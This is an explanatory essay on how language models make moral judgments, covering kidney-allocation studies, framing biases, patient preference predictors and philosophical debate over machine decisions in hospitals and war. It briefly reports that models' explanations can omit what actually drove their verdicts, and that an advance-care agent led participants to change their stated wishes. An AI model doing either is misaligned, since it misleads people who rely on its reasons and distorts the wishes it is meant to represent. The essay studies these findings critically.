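The models nearly always agreed with the human majority when the patients differed only in age or drinking, favouring the younger patient and the lighter drinker. Some models disagreed with the majority when the patients differed only in their number of dependants. Most people preferred the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the one with fewer.

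The gap widened when considerations conflicted. Dickerson and colleagues compared the models with 289 people on eight patient profiles, which combined young or old, light or heavy drinker, and healthy or in remission from cancer. People usually gave age more weight than drinking, but might pass over a young patient who drank heavily and had also had cancer. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of drinking or cancer history, and several other models gave drinking more weight than age. In other cases, chosen because people disagree about them, most models often chose differently from the majority. They gave more weight to the years a patient would gain and the hours they would work after the transplant, while people gave more weight to time on the waiting list.

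The models also hesitated less than people. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across nearly all the pairs of patients, while the models hardly ever did. Most models' choices changed little when the option was instead "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". But the models in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* mostly preferred to draw lots, so how decisive a model looks depends on the cases and on which models researchers test.

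Dickerson and colleagues then tried to close the gap by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. They had 40 decisions from each of 132 people, and used 30 for training and 10 for testing. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 58.0% of the test decisions to 76.7%. A decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases through a chain of yes-or-no questions, reached 77.6% on the same data. A program can evidently match people's kidney choices about as well as a tuned language model without anything that looks like moral reasoning. (No program could reach 100% from the patients' details alone if people given the same details choose differently.)

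Fine-tuning was less successful with hesitation. The models learned roughly how often people hesitate and flip the coin, but not in which cases. Over 60% of the models' coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

### Rated better than an expert

Other researchers ask people to read answers and say which is better. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, collected explanations of why ten acts were or were not wrong. They chose the best human explanations from those written by 68 philosophy students, and took GPT-4's first answer each time, with a length limit. The 286 American adults who compared the ten pairs were not told that a computer had written half of the passages, and only seven guessed it.

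Scores could range from −10, if a participant always preferred the computer's passage, to +10, if they always preferred the student's. Someone who preferred the computer six times and the student four would score −2. The average was −2.96 for intelligence, −2.10 for agreement, −1.17 for virtue and almost exactly zero for compassion. GPT-4 therefore had a clear but not enormous lead over the students. After learning that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of participants correctly identified the computer's passage more than half the time, and most said length and word choice had helped.

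Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues ran a harder test, released in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 American adults first rated GPT-3.5-turbo's moral explanations slightly above other people's. Then 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". The participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and equally nuanced. Scientific American quotes the researchers' conclusion that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

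An earlier comparison with the same column, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), asked online participants, business students and a panel of experts to rate the usefulness of advice from GPT-4 and from Appiah, and found no significant difference. Newer models scored higher than people in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), which rates proposals for a way out of a dilemma on criteria from deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Out of 100, people averaged 74, Claude Sonnet 4.5 83, Qwen 3.5 84 and GPT-5 89.

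Most of the cases in Aharoni's study, which included robbing a man at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, hardly called for a judgment. Participants were largely comparing the quality of two explanations, and GPT-4 writes tidier prose than most undergraduates. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from the study that these models judge moral cases better than people, or even than Appiah.

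Style may explain much of the AI systems' lead. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the preference for AI answers to style. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which explained only part of its higher ratings. Participants' beliefs about the author also matter. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed people justifications by humans and by two old GPT-3.5 models. Readers agreed less with a judgment when they believed a machine had written it, whether or not one had. In the hardest dilemmas, though, they agreed more with the machines' answers than with people's, often because they mistook the machines' answers for human ones.

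Still, ratings are some evidence. Nobody can measure moral correctness directly, and Appiah's own standing rests partly on readers finding his arguments good on reflection. If careful readers who know the subject and cannot tell the authors apart keep preferring one adviser's reasons, that ought to count in the adviser's favour. But each rater in these studies saw one answer to one version of a question, so they could not tell whether the model would have given the opposite advice, equally well written, if someone had put the question differently.

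### The same case in other words

Suppose Anna is already on a ventilator that Ben also needs. One triage officer asks a model, "Should we move the ventilator to Ben?" Another asks, "Should we leave the ventilator with Anna?" If the model tends to answer "no", it may answer "no" to both, so whether Anna keeps the ventilator would depend on how the question was worded.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found this tendency in most of the models they tested, but not in people. They also found that the models had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, than people did. Their first study tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The models and 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems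 that set self-interest against the common good. On those nine problems, the models were more altruistic than the people. A second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas to separate the two biases. A third, with 491, found both biases again in responses to everyday quarrels from the internet forum Reddit.

Omission bias is not obviously a fault. Many deontologists hold that killing is worse than letting die, and in the usual dilemmas the option that saves more lives also requires acting. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* notes that such cases do not separate a dislike of utilitarian reasoning from a dislike of action. But Cheung and colleagues found that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting broke a moral rule, and deontology gives no reason for that. The bias towards "no" is even harder to defend, because no moral theory makes the right treatment for Anna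 depend on how the question is phrased.

The fourth study suggests that the biases come from tuning a model to be a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed them, but the untuned version did not, and neither did a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. Developers commonly tune chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, so the process that makes a model's advice pleasing may also make it less consistent. Maier told Dolan that ratings alone are therefore not enough to detect such biases.

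Smaller changes can also alter a model's answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" had this effect, and argued that earlier conclusions about models' moral views therefore do not hold. Some models give different answers even when the question stays the same. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports 1,000 answers from each of two OpenAI models to the trolley problem and the footbridge dilemma. In the first, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path.

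| Share of answers | GPT-4o: yes | GPT-4o: no | o1-mini: yes | o1-mini: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever? | 41.5% | 30.7% | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Push the man? | 0.0% | 89.0% | 40.1% | 19.4% |

In the remaining cases, the model gave no clear answer or refused to respond. GPT-4o could have given either verdict in a single trial of the lever case, and someone who read only that answer would not have known that the verdict could vary. Switching from GPT-4o to o1-mini would also have changed the advice a user received about killing one person to save five, perhaps without the user noticing.

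Those models are now old, and some of the findings no longer hold for the newest ones. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) splits the bias into components, such as a preference for a particular word or for an option's position. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 5 scored −0.32 on one component, where zero means no bias. At the maximum reasoning setting it scored +0.02, which was indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.5 was also close to zero on every component once it reasoned even a little. But GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, still reached +0.32 on one component at a low reasoning setting. A hospital that chose a small model to save money, or turned reasoning off to get faster answers, could reintroduce a bias that the best models mostly no longer show.

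It is less clear whether omission bias has persisted. *OMIT the Action* (2026) criticises Cheung and colleagues for using only 13 paired cases, few families of models and a single contrast between utilitarian and deontological choices. It offers a broader test and looks for ways to reduce the bias, but such a test cannot show whether the original models were typical of their time. The preference for whichever patient comes first persisted into late 2025, when Gandhi and Balas measured it in a version of GPT-5.

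Testers also need to repeat these checks in the language the hospital uses. A model learns from different texts in each language, so a good result in English is weak evidence of how it will perform at a hospital that works in Hebrew. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* compares biases in English, Hebrew and Russian.

### Is the stated reason the real one?

A model that answers "no" to both officers can defend each answer persuasively without mentioning the wording that made the difference. Researchers have compared the reasoning that models write before answering with the explanations they give afterwards, and found that the reasoning appealed more to duties and the explanations more to good consequences. This does not prove that either is false, since a person may also refuse to push somebody off a bridge out of horror and later defend the refusal by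 its results. But a reader who sees only the explanation may misjudge which considerations the model relied on.

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) tests whether a model's reasons are consistent with each other by translating its answers into formal logic and looking for conflicts. In a case about whether a hospital should fund a children's wing, one prompt led to the claim that doing so would certainly sacrifice adults for a greater total benefit, and another to the claim that it only might. One answer treated putting children first as definitely a moral error, another as possibly one. A hospital board that read only one of these answers could miss the inconsistency.

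Removing such clashes would not by itself make the judgments good. The DeepSeek models that always chose the younger kidney patient were consistent, but many people would still think it wrong to choose a younger patient who drank heavily and had a history of cancer. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that rewarding models for their own moral arguments made them more decisive but also easier to argue out of their judgments.

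### People are inconsistent too

People have most of these faults as well. Psychologists documented omission bias in humans long before chatbots existed. Dickerson and colleagues describe people's preferences in the contested kidney cases as unstable. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) treats giving the same advice on the same issue as a basic requirement for a moral adviser, but adds that human judgment often fails it, because morally irrelevant details of a description can lead people to contradict themselves. The readers in Garcia's study who marked down an argument because they thought a machine had written it made this kind of mistake.

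Some of the evidence about people is weaker than it looks, because a test can count a changed answer as an error only if everyone agrees that the change in the question was irrelevant, as with the order of two names. Garcia and colleagues also found that people more readily endorsed sacrificing one person to save several when they would not have to do it with their own hands. The two GPT-3.5 models showed the same pattern more strongly. Some philosophers call that inconsistency, but others think that pushing a man to his death is worse than killing him by pulling a lever.

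Readers can also confuse disagreement between people with inconsistency in one person. In the first kidney experiment, 17.3% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of choices by the eight models for which Dickerson and colleagues list a figure. This does not show that people are erratic, because a hundred doctors who each followed a firm rule, but not all the same one, would produce a similar spread. It also does not show that the models are too rigid, because one doctor who saw the same pair 60 times might also give the same answer every time. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult one model repeatedly, so its answers should reflect the range of views in the population. That makes sense if the model is supposed to represent the public, but if it is supposed to apply a policy, patients with the same condition have a strong claim to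 the same answer.

A fair comparison would test the model against the people who would otherwise decide, here triage officers, rather than students or online volunteers. Each officer would see the same case twice, some weeks apart, with the patients in a different order or the question reversed. The model would get the same pairs, in the version, language and reasoning setting the hospital plans to use. Both the officers and the model could say that they were unable to choose. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, when ChatGPT or Claude Sonnet declined to answer, the researchers told it to pick one of the options. That is reasonable for an experiment, but it hides refusals that a hospital would want to know about. Testers would then count how often each officer and the model reversed their own decisions. Where the hospital's policy gives a definite answer, they could also count mistakes.

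Cheung and colleagues came fairly close to this by giving people and models the same reworded dilemmas, and people answered more consistently. But their participants were members of the public, and their models were much weaker than those now available. A current model that reasons before it answers might well be more consistent than tired officers at the end of a night shift.

Besides testing the officer alone and the model alone, the hospital should test the officer with the model's answer on the screen, because it is likely to use the model to advise an officer. Maier and his colleagues did not study whether biased advice influences people's decisions, but the 2023 work on ChatGPT found that it does. An officer who is fairly consistent alone could therefore become less so with an inconsistent adviser.

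## Can an AI system decide for a patient who can no longer choose?

A hospital that allocates ventilators or livers needs one standard for all its patients. A decision about only one patient's treatment can instead follow that patient's own values, so society doesn't have to agree on what is good for everyone. But when the patient can no longer say what those values imply, somebody else has to work it out.

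*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who can no longer choose. S, a 26-year-old married woman, has a cardiac arrest at home, and lack of oxygen severely damages her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, shows no sign of awareness and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

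### Two legal tests

When patients can no longer make their own medical decisions, most American states give those decisions to a surrogate. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007), the surrogate is whoever the patient appointed or, failing that, a relative whom state law identifies through a fixed order of relationships. The surrogate should use "substituted judgment", which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this test into a factual question about what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances and a moral claim that others should decide the same way. An AI system that predicts patients' preferences can help only with the factual question.

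States may also demand strong evidence. In *Cruzan* (1990), the parents of a woman in a persistent vegetative state wanted to stop her tube feeding. The US Supreme Court held that Missouri could require clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted this. A computer's estimate that S would probably refuse feeding might not meet that standard, even if well founded.

In England and Wales, section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out a best-interests test. The decision-maker must consider all the relevant circumstances, including the patient's past and present wishes and feelings, any relevant written statement, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced the patient's own decision. The decision-maker must also consider whether the patient is likely to regain capacity, and must consult carers and others interested in the patient's welfare where this is practicable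 and appropriate. If the treatment sustains life, a desire to bring about the patient's death must not motivate the decision.

According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the best-interests test is objective, not a substituted judgment about what the patient would have wanted, and no factor has priority over the others. The UK Supreme Court brought the two approaches closer in *Aintree v James* (2013), holding that the test's purpose is to consider matters from the patient's point of view.

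An English patient can appoint an attorney to make health decisions, but the attorney must be an individual aged 18 or over, which rules out software. The attorney can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document appointing them expressly allows it. If S had appointed nobody and had not validly refused the treatment in advance, her doctors would normally decide after consulting her family, and the Court of Protection could settle a dispute. Her husband and parents could not decide for her merely because they are relatives. A prediction could still be evidence of her beliefs and values, which the doctors must consider as far as they can reasonably find them out.

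### How often relatives are right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which patients chose treatments for hypothetical situations and surrogates predicted their choices. More than 90% of the scenarios concerned treatment needed to save or sustain life. In one, the patient had been in a coma for months after a stroke, could not breathe without a machine and was unlikely to wake. The choice was whether doctors should try to revive the patient if the heart stopped. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right 68% of the time.

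Accuracy varies widely around that average, depending on the condition. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that surrogates were right 79% of the time in scenarios about the patient's current health, but only 58% of the time in those involving dementia, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

Surrogates chosen by the patient predicted the patient's wishes no more accurately than next of kin, and discussing those wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. Discussion may still help in some settings, since *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs that linked earlier discussion with a 29% increase in accuracy. Some errors may come from the surrogate's own attitude to risk. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people wanted to respect their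 partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside.

### Predicting from similar people

Shalowitz and colleagues proposed in 2007 that a computer could make the prediction. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* credits the formal proposal for a Patient Preference Predictor to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. It would work as follows:

1. Researchers ask a large, representative sample of people which treatments they would want in various situations, and record characteristics such as age, religion and education.
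2. A statistical model finds which characteristics go with which preferences.
3. When a patient loses capacity and nobody knows what they wanted, a doctor enters the patient's characteristics and condition.
4. The model estimates the probability that the patient would want the treatment. It might find, for example, that 90% of similar people would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had advanced Alzheimer's disease.

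The first version was much cruder because Shalowitz and colleagues lacked data on how groups differ, so they used one rule for all Americans. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule predicted patients' choices correctly 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. The researchers thought both figures were high because many of these scenarios were easy. Still, a rule that used no facts about the individual did as well as people who had often known the patient for years. A personalised system should therefore have to be more accurate than both such a rule and the relatives before anyone concludes that its personal data are useful.

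### Predicting from the patient's own words

The P4, the personalised version that Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024, would start with a language model already trained on general text. Developers would collect S's emails, social media posts, health records and answers to questionnaires about treatment, ideally with permission she gave while she was well. They might add her choices in exercises where she traded one value off against another, or relatives' answers about her. They would then fine-tune the model on this material. They could train the model more times on a medical questionnaire than on her shopping history to give the questionnaire more influence.

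Someone would then describe S's condition to the system and ask what she would want. The system should predict her answer, how certain she would be of it, and how much she would want her family involved. The older kind of predictor might indicate that most young women in her position would refuse feeding, while a P4 trained on what she wrote might indicate that S would want it.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a later defence of the idea, cites a simulation of 1,052 people based on two-hour interviews about their lives. The simulation predicted people's answers to a general survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy on treatment choices would be much better than most surrogates manage. It would be, but the simulation's 85%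 is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, so the share of answers it predicted correctly was lower. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, a simulation 85% as accurate would get 68% right. The survey was also not about end-of-life care.

### The tests so far

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025), a Swiss study, is the best direct test of a predictor. It used survey data from 1,811 people to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in a health record, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners did. The highest average accuracy was 70.6%, measured on people whose answers the model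 had not been trained on. This figure shouldn't be compared with the 68% in the 2006 review, because the questions were different. The comparison with partners in the same sample is more informative, but it still concerns survey answers from healthy and sick people, not decisions at a bedside.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Singapore in which 15 people aged 40 or over trained an AI agent to represent them in advance care planning, the process of recording wishes for future treatment. Six could not name anyone they trusted to represent them. The participants entered what mattered to them in daily life, their goals for care, and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to a final illness with relatives in conflict. In each, they decided whether they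 wanted CPR, saw the agent's recommendation and reasons, and gave feedback. The agent used GPT-4o, and "training" it meant adding the participant's latest answers to its instructions.

The agent's recommendation matched the choice participants had just made in 56 of 75 decisions (75%). In nine others, it recommended the opposite and participants changed their minds to agree with it, bringing total agreement to 65 decisions (86.7%). Recommending the majority's answer in each scenario to all 15 participants would have matched 53 of their original choices. That comparison is slightly unfair to the agent, since nobody could have known the majority's answers beforehand, but it leaves little evidence that the personal information helped much.

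The nine changes of mind are ambiguous. One participant said the agent had given her words for what she was feeling, as good advice often does. Another complained that it was too agreeable and never challenged him. It is a problem if a system meant to represent people's wishes also changes those wishes, because their later agreement can't show that it had understood their original wishes.

No published test has validated any of these systems on real end-of-life decisions. In April 2026 Earp and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of the P4. Validation is difficult because the patient cannot confirm the prediction and may die as a result of it. Patients who recover may not answer as they would have before. Researchers could partly test a system by using only earlier data to predict the choices of people close to losing capacity, then comparing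 the predictions with what those people say shortly before losing it and after any recovery.

### Is a correct prediction enough?

Even if the older predictor is right that S would refuse feeding, critics object that she would lose treatment because of facts about other people. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the objection that decisions should reflect a patient's own values, not correlations with race, age or socioeconomic status. The P4 partly avoids this problem because it uses S's own words. Some critics also require the decision-maker to appreciate her reasons, but Earp and colleagues point out that nobody requires this of relatives. If her husband correctly remembered that she would refuse feeding, doctors would take this seriously even if he did not know why.

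Even a correct prediction of S's answer is not a choice made by S, who may never have thought about tube feeding. Her husband's guess isn't her choice either, so this objection is a stronger reason not to claim that S decided than not to use the prediction as evidence. It is also a reason to ask people while they can still answer. Some commentators on the P4 have suggested using it to draft an advance directive, a document stating which treatments a person wants or refuses, for the person to correct and approve. This seems the best use of the technology, because the person makes the choice. But most people never complete a directive, despite decades of encouragement, and existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises.

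Designers also have to decide what counts as a correct prediction. In a BMJ blog post, developers of a resuscitation predictor ask whether it should predict the instruction in the patient's record, the one the patient would have wanted, or the one doctor and patient would have agreed on. Earp and colleagues would set aside a refusal that came only from a fear of needles and follow the patient's deeper values. Somebody would then have to decide which of S's wishes were fears and which were values. Comparing the predictions with her stated choices would not show whether that person had decided correctly.

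### Changing wishes and misleading records

People's wishes change with age and illness. Nine of the 15 participants in Singapore revised at least one preference during a single workshop, and several said that having young children made a difference. Earp and colleagues reply that a P4 could use data from the last weeks before a patient lost capacity, whereas a directive may be many years old. This reply works well for a sudden accident like S's but is less convincing for dementia, where years may pass between the patient's last clear statement and the decision. Someone who once said they would refuse antibiotics may now seem content. A prediction based on their earlier wishes would point to refusal, but English law also requires the doctor to consider how they feel today.

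The data used to predict a patient's wishes may be inaccurate. People often present an edited version of themselves on social media. Earp and colleagues rightly note that people may also say what sounds respectable in a formal planning conversation, but that does not make old posts more reliable. Medical records are not necessarily better. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' expressed wishes agreed with the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time. A model trained to predict those orders could be very accurate and still get patients' wishes wrong. Earp and colleagues suggest using interviews and questionnaires, and letting people exclude any source they don't want used.

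A fine-tuned model may also reproduce opinions that were common in its original training text. This would most harm people with unusual views, who have the most to gain from a personal predictor. Technical methods might reduce the problem, but a language model can sound equally confident whether it has hundreds of relevant statements from S or one remark in an email. Earp and colleagues therefore want a P4 to state how confident it is.

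*Patient preference predictors revisited* uses the example of severe brain injury to argue that predictors must also account for the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships to be clinically relevant.

### What families want

A 2011 review by Wendler and Rid, which HealthDay summarised, covered 2,854 surrogates and found that the emotional harm of deciding for a patient often lasted months and sometimes years. A prediction might comfort S's husband if it confirmed what he already thought.

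Many surrogates who would welcome a prediction still want to make the decision themselves. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of using predictors. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than the patient's predicted choice. Surrogates thought that they, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. They also worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care or that the predictions would be biased against minorities.

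Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. One participant in Singapore said she would trust the agent over relatives who might want her to live no matter what. Another, whose husband had died, chose CPR in most scenarios although she knew it seldom works, because she wanted her children to know that somebody had tried. A prediction based only on her views on pain and survival would leave out that reason.

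A prediction can also make a family's position harder. If a P4 predicted that S would refuse feeding, her parents might feel they had to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and that families could choose not to use the system unless the patient was known to want it. Leaving the choice to families works when they agree, but S's husband might ask for a prediction while her parents object. Somebody would then have to decide whether to run the system, who may see the result and how much it should count.

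## Is anything lost if the machine chooses as well as a person?

Relatives who want to decide for a patient themselves may simply doubt that the software is accurate. But several philosophers think something would be lost even if a machine chose as well as a person.

To test their arguments, suppose that two hospitals face the choice between Anna and Ben, and hundreds of similar choices. At Northside, a physician decides who gets the ventilator, while at Southside software decides and nobody reviews its choice. Both hospitals pick the same patients, the same number survive, and the families hear the same explanation. Ben dies in either case, so if Southside has treated him worse, it must be because of how it made the choice.

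### Someone who grasps what is at stake

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that handing over such decisions risks degrading the patient's dignity, even if human experts would agree with every one of them. She reasons roughly as follows:

1. Everyone is entitled to what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which we owe people simply because they are moral agents, beings who can act on moral reasons.
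2. When a decision could end or transform somebody's life, recognition respect requires another moral agent to "bear the moral weight". That agent must understand what the decision means for this person, endorse it and take responsibility for it.
3. Software cannot do this, because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share our vulnerability.
4. Southside therefore denies Ben respect that it owes him.

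Susienka is thinking mainly of people who already have duties to each other, such as a doctor and a patient or a judge and a defendant. Her second step fits these relationships well, because we would think less of a physician who left Ben to die and felt nothing, even if the choice was correct.

But many human institutions do not meet this requirement either. If Northside follows New York's plan, the triage officer who decides Ben's case never meets him. Susienka could answer that Northside fails him too, since she objects to turning such moments into "merely bureaucratic affairs". Her argument would then apply to impersonal triage by people as well as by machines. Some of that impersonality has a purpose, because an officer who does not know who the patients are cannot favour a friend.

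Susienka also objects that a statistical system judges people by what happened to others like them, whereas "I deserve a judgment about my case". She goes too far in claiming that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probabilities. If nine in ten patients with Ben's condition recover on a ventilator, his physician has good reason to expect that he will. Much of the physician's own expertise also comes from other patients' outcomes. A more reasonable worry is that a score may omit something unusual about Ben that a physician would notice. But that is a worry about results, because the two hospitals would then sometimes choose differently.

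Her other argument is that delegating hard decisions harms the people who delegate them. People who apply a rule to real patients keep asking whether it is a good rule, and they may lose that habit if software applies it for them. For hospitals this may be her most important point, although it too is partly about long-term results. Northside and Southside could do equally well this year, but perhaps only Northside's staff would be able to notice in five years that the rule had become a bad one.

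Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option despite the loss, and that people mistreated by biased officials might prefer it.

### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised two objections to autonomous weapons. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a list of rules, so no programmed machine can have it. Danaher (2015), in *Should we stop killer robots?*, replies that a machine can learn from examples without anyone writing the rules down. Their other objection would apply even to a machine that chose perfectly:

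1. Whoever decides to kill should do so for the right reasons. There is something wrong with a soldier who attacks only lawful targets but does it out of racial hatred.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, and these probably require consciousness.
3. Machines have no such states.
4. There is therefore a serious moral reason not to let machines decide whom to kill, although other considerations may outweigh it.

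In a later paper with Skerker, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Purves and Jenkins concede that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) builds on this point, arguing that because real soldiers sometimes kill out of hatred or revenge, it may be better to use a machine that cannot have bad motives than troops who will probably, but not certainly, have good ones. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also calls the objection unsound.

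Fair lotteries are another problem for extending the argument to hospitals. A coin has no beliefs, desires or reasons, yet few people think that a fair draw between patients with equal claims wrongs the loser. A defender of the argument can answer that people had a good reason to choose the draw, since the claims were equal. But people can also have good reasons to choose a scoring rule, and then the software that applies it doesn't need reasons of its own either. A hospital that simply asks a language model who should live can't use this defence, because nobody's reasons support the result.

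A similar reply can be made about autonomous weapons in war. According to *A case for "killer robots"*, the philosopher Susanne Burri argues that such a weapon need not be a sophisticated moral thinker, as long as a conscientious commander deploys it only where it can identify sufficient conditions for permissible killing. The commander then supplies the moral reasons, as the people who write a triage rule do in a hospital.

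The argument also becomes much harder to accept when results differ. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who is slow and picks a wrong target 20% of the time. A machine that understands nothing about morality picks a wrong target 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, choosing the soldier means 150 more wrong targets. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who opposes a ban in the debate published as *The Case for Banning Killer Robots*, argues that people already kill far too many civilians in war and that technology should be used to protect them. Purves and his co-authors accept some of this. They claim only that good motives count for something, and they do not say how many lives would outweigh those motives.

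### Dignity in war and in hospital

Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, made an influential argument from dignity in a 2013 report on lethal robots. He asked whether letting machines decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong, even if they could follow the laws of war and save lives on average. He argued that nobody should be killed deliberately unless somebody has first considered whether to spare them, and that considering this properly requires a conscience and an understanding of what death means. A machine has no morality and is not mortal, so in his view it treats the people it kills as objects.

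The philosopher Robert Sparrow takes a related view in *Robots and Respect*. He grants that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, but he still thinks there is something wrong with such targeting. As Skerker and colleagues explain, Sparrow believes that even in war an attacker must relate to the enemy as one person to another, and that letting a robot select the target breaks this relationship and treats the enemy "like vermin".

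Ordinary weapons make both views hard to defend. A gunner who shells a trench ten miles away does not consider whether to spare any particular soldier in it, and neither does someone who lays a mine. If dignity requires such consideration, much of modern warfare already violates it. Heyns's supporters could condemn those practices too, but they would then need to explain what makes autonomous weapons especially bad.

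Skerker and colleagues try to explain what would be lost with an unwritten contract between soldiers. Soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only by other human beings, who can understand the value of the life they may take. A commander who sends a machine breaks this contract, because nobody can transfer a permission to something incapable of holding it. The proposal distinguishes a robot from a gunner, but it relies on the disputed doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war have an equal right to kill each other. Skerker and colleagues do not expect to convince people who reject that doctrine.

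None of this is easy to apply to Southside, because Ben has made no contract with other patients and the hospital is failing to save him rather than killing him. Dignity also does not always depend on whether a person or a machine decides. In the German airliner case, the court found a violation even though a human minister would have given the order.

### Can a machine wrong anybody?

Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, distinguishes harming people from wronging them. A heart attack can kill somebody but cannot violate their right to life, because only moral agents can wrong people. She thinks a computer could be a moral agent only if it were conscious and could feel pleasure, pain and emotion. If Southside's software unfairly passed over Ben, it would therefore have harmed him without wronging him. His family would have no wrongdoer to accuse face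 to face, and such accusations can help victims come to terms with what happened and win public recognition of an injustice.

Alrawashdeh leaves room for computers to make some decisions. She distinguishes original decisions, such as writing a rule, from derivative decisions, which apply it. In her example, a nurse follows hospital guidelines and puts a young woman with chest pain low in the queue, because young women rarely have heart problems. The woman has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are responsible, not the nurse. By the same reasoning, Southside could let software apply New York's colour codes if somebody accepts responsibility for them.

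Her argument counts more heavily against a language model that supplies its own standard. But even then, people decided to install the model and let it choose, and Ben's family could accuse them of treating his life carelessly. The software's inability to wrong Ben therefore does not mean that nobody has wronged him. (How to divide the blame among those people is a harder question.)

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes that military robots should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it appropriately. This ability might make them safer after a mistake. But on Alrawashdeh's view, a robot without experience of pain or loss would still not understand what it had done.

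### Taking a moral verdict on trust

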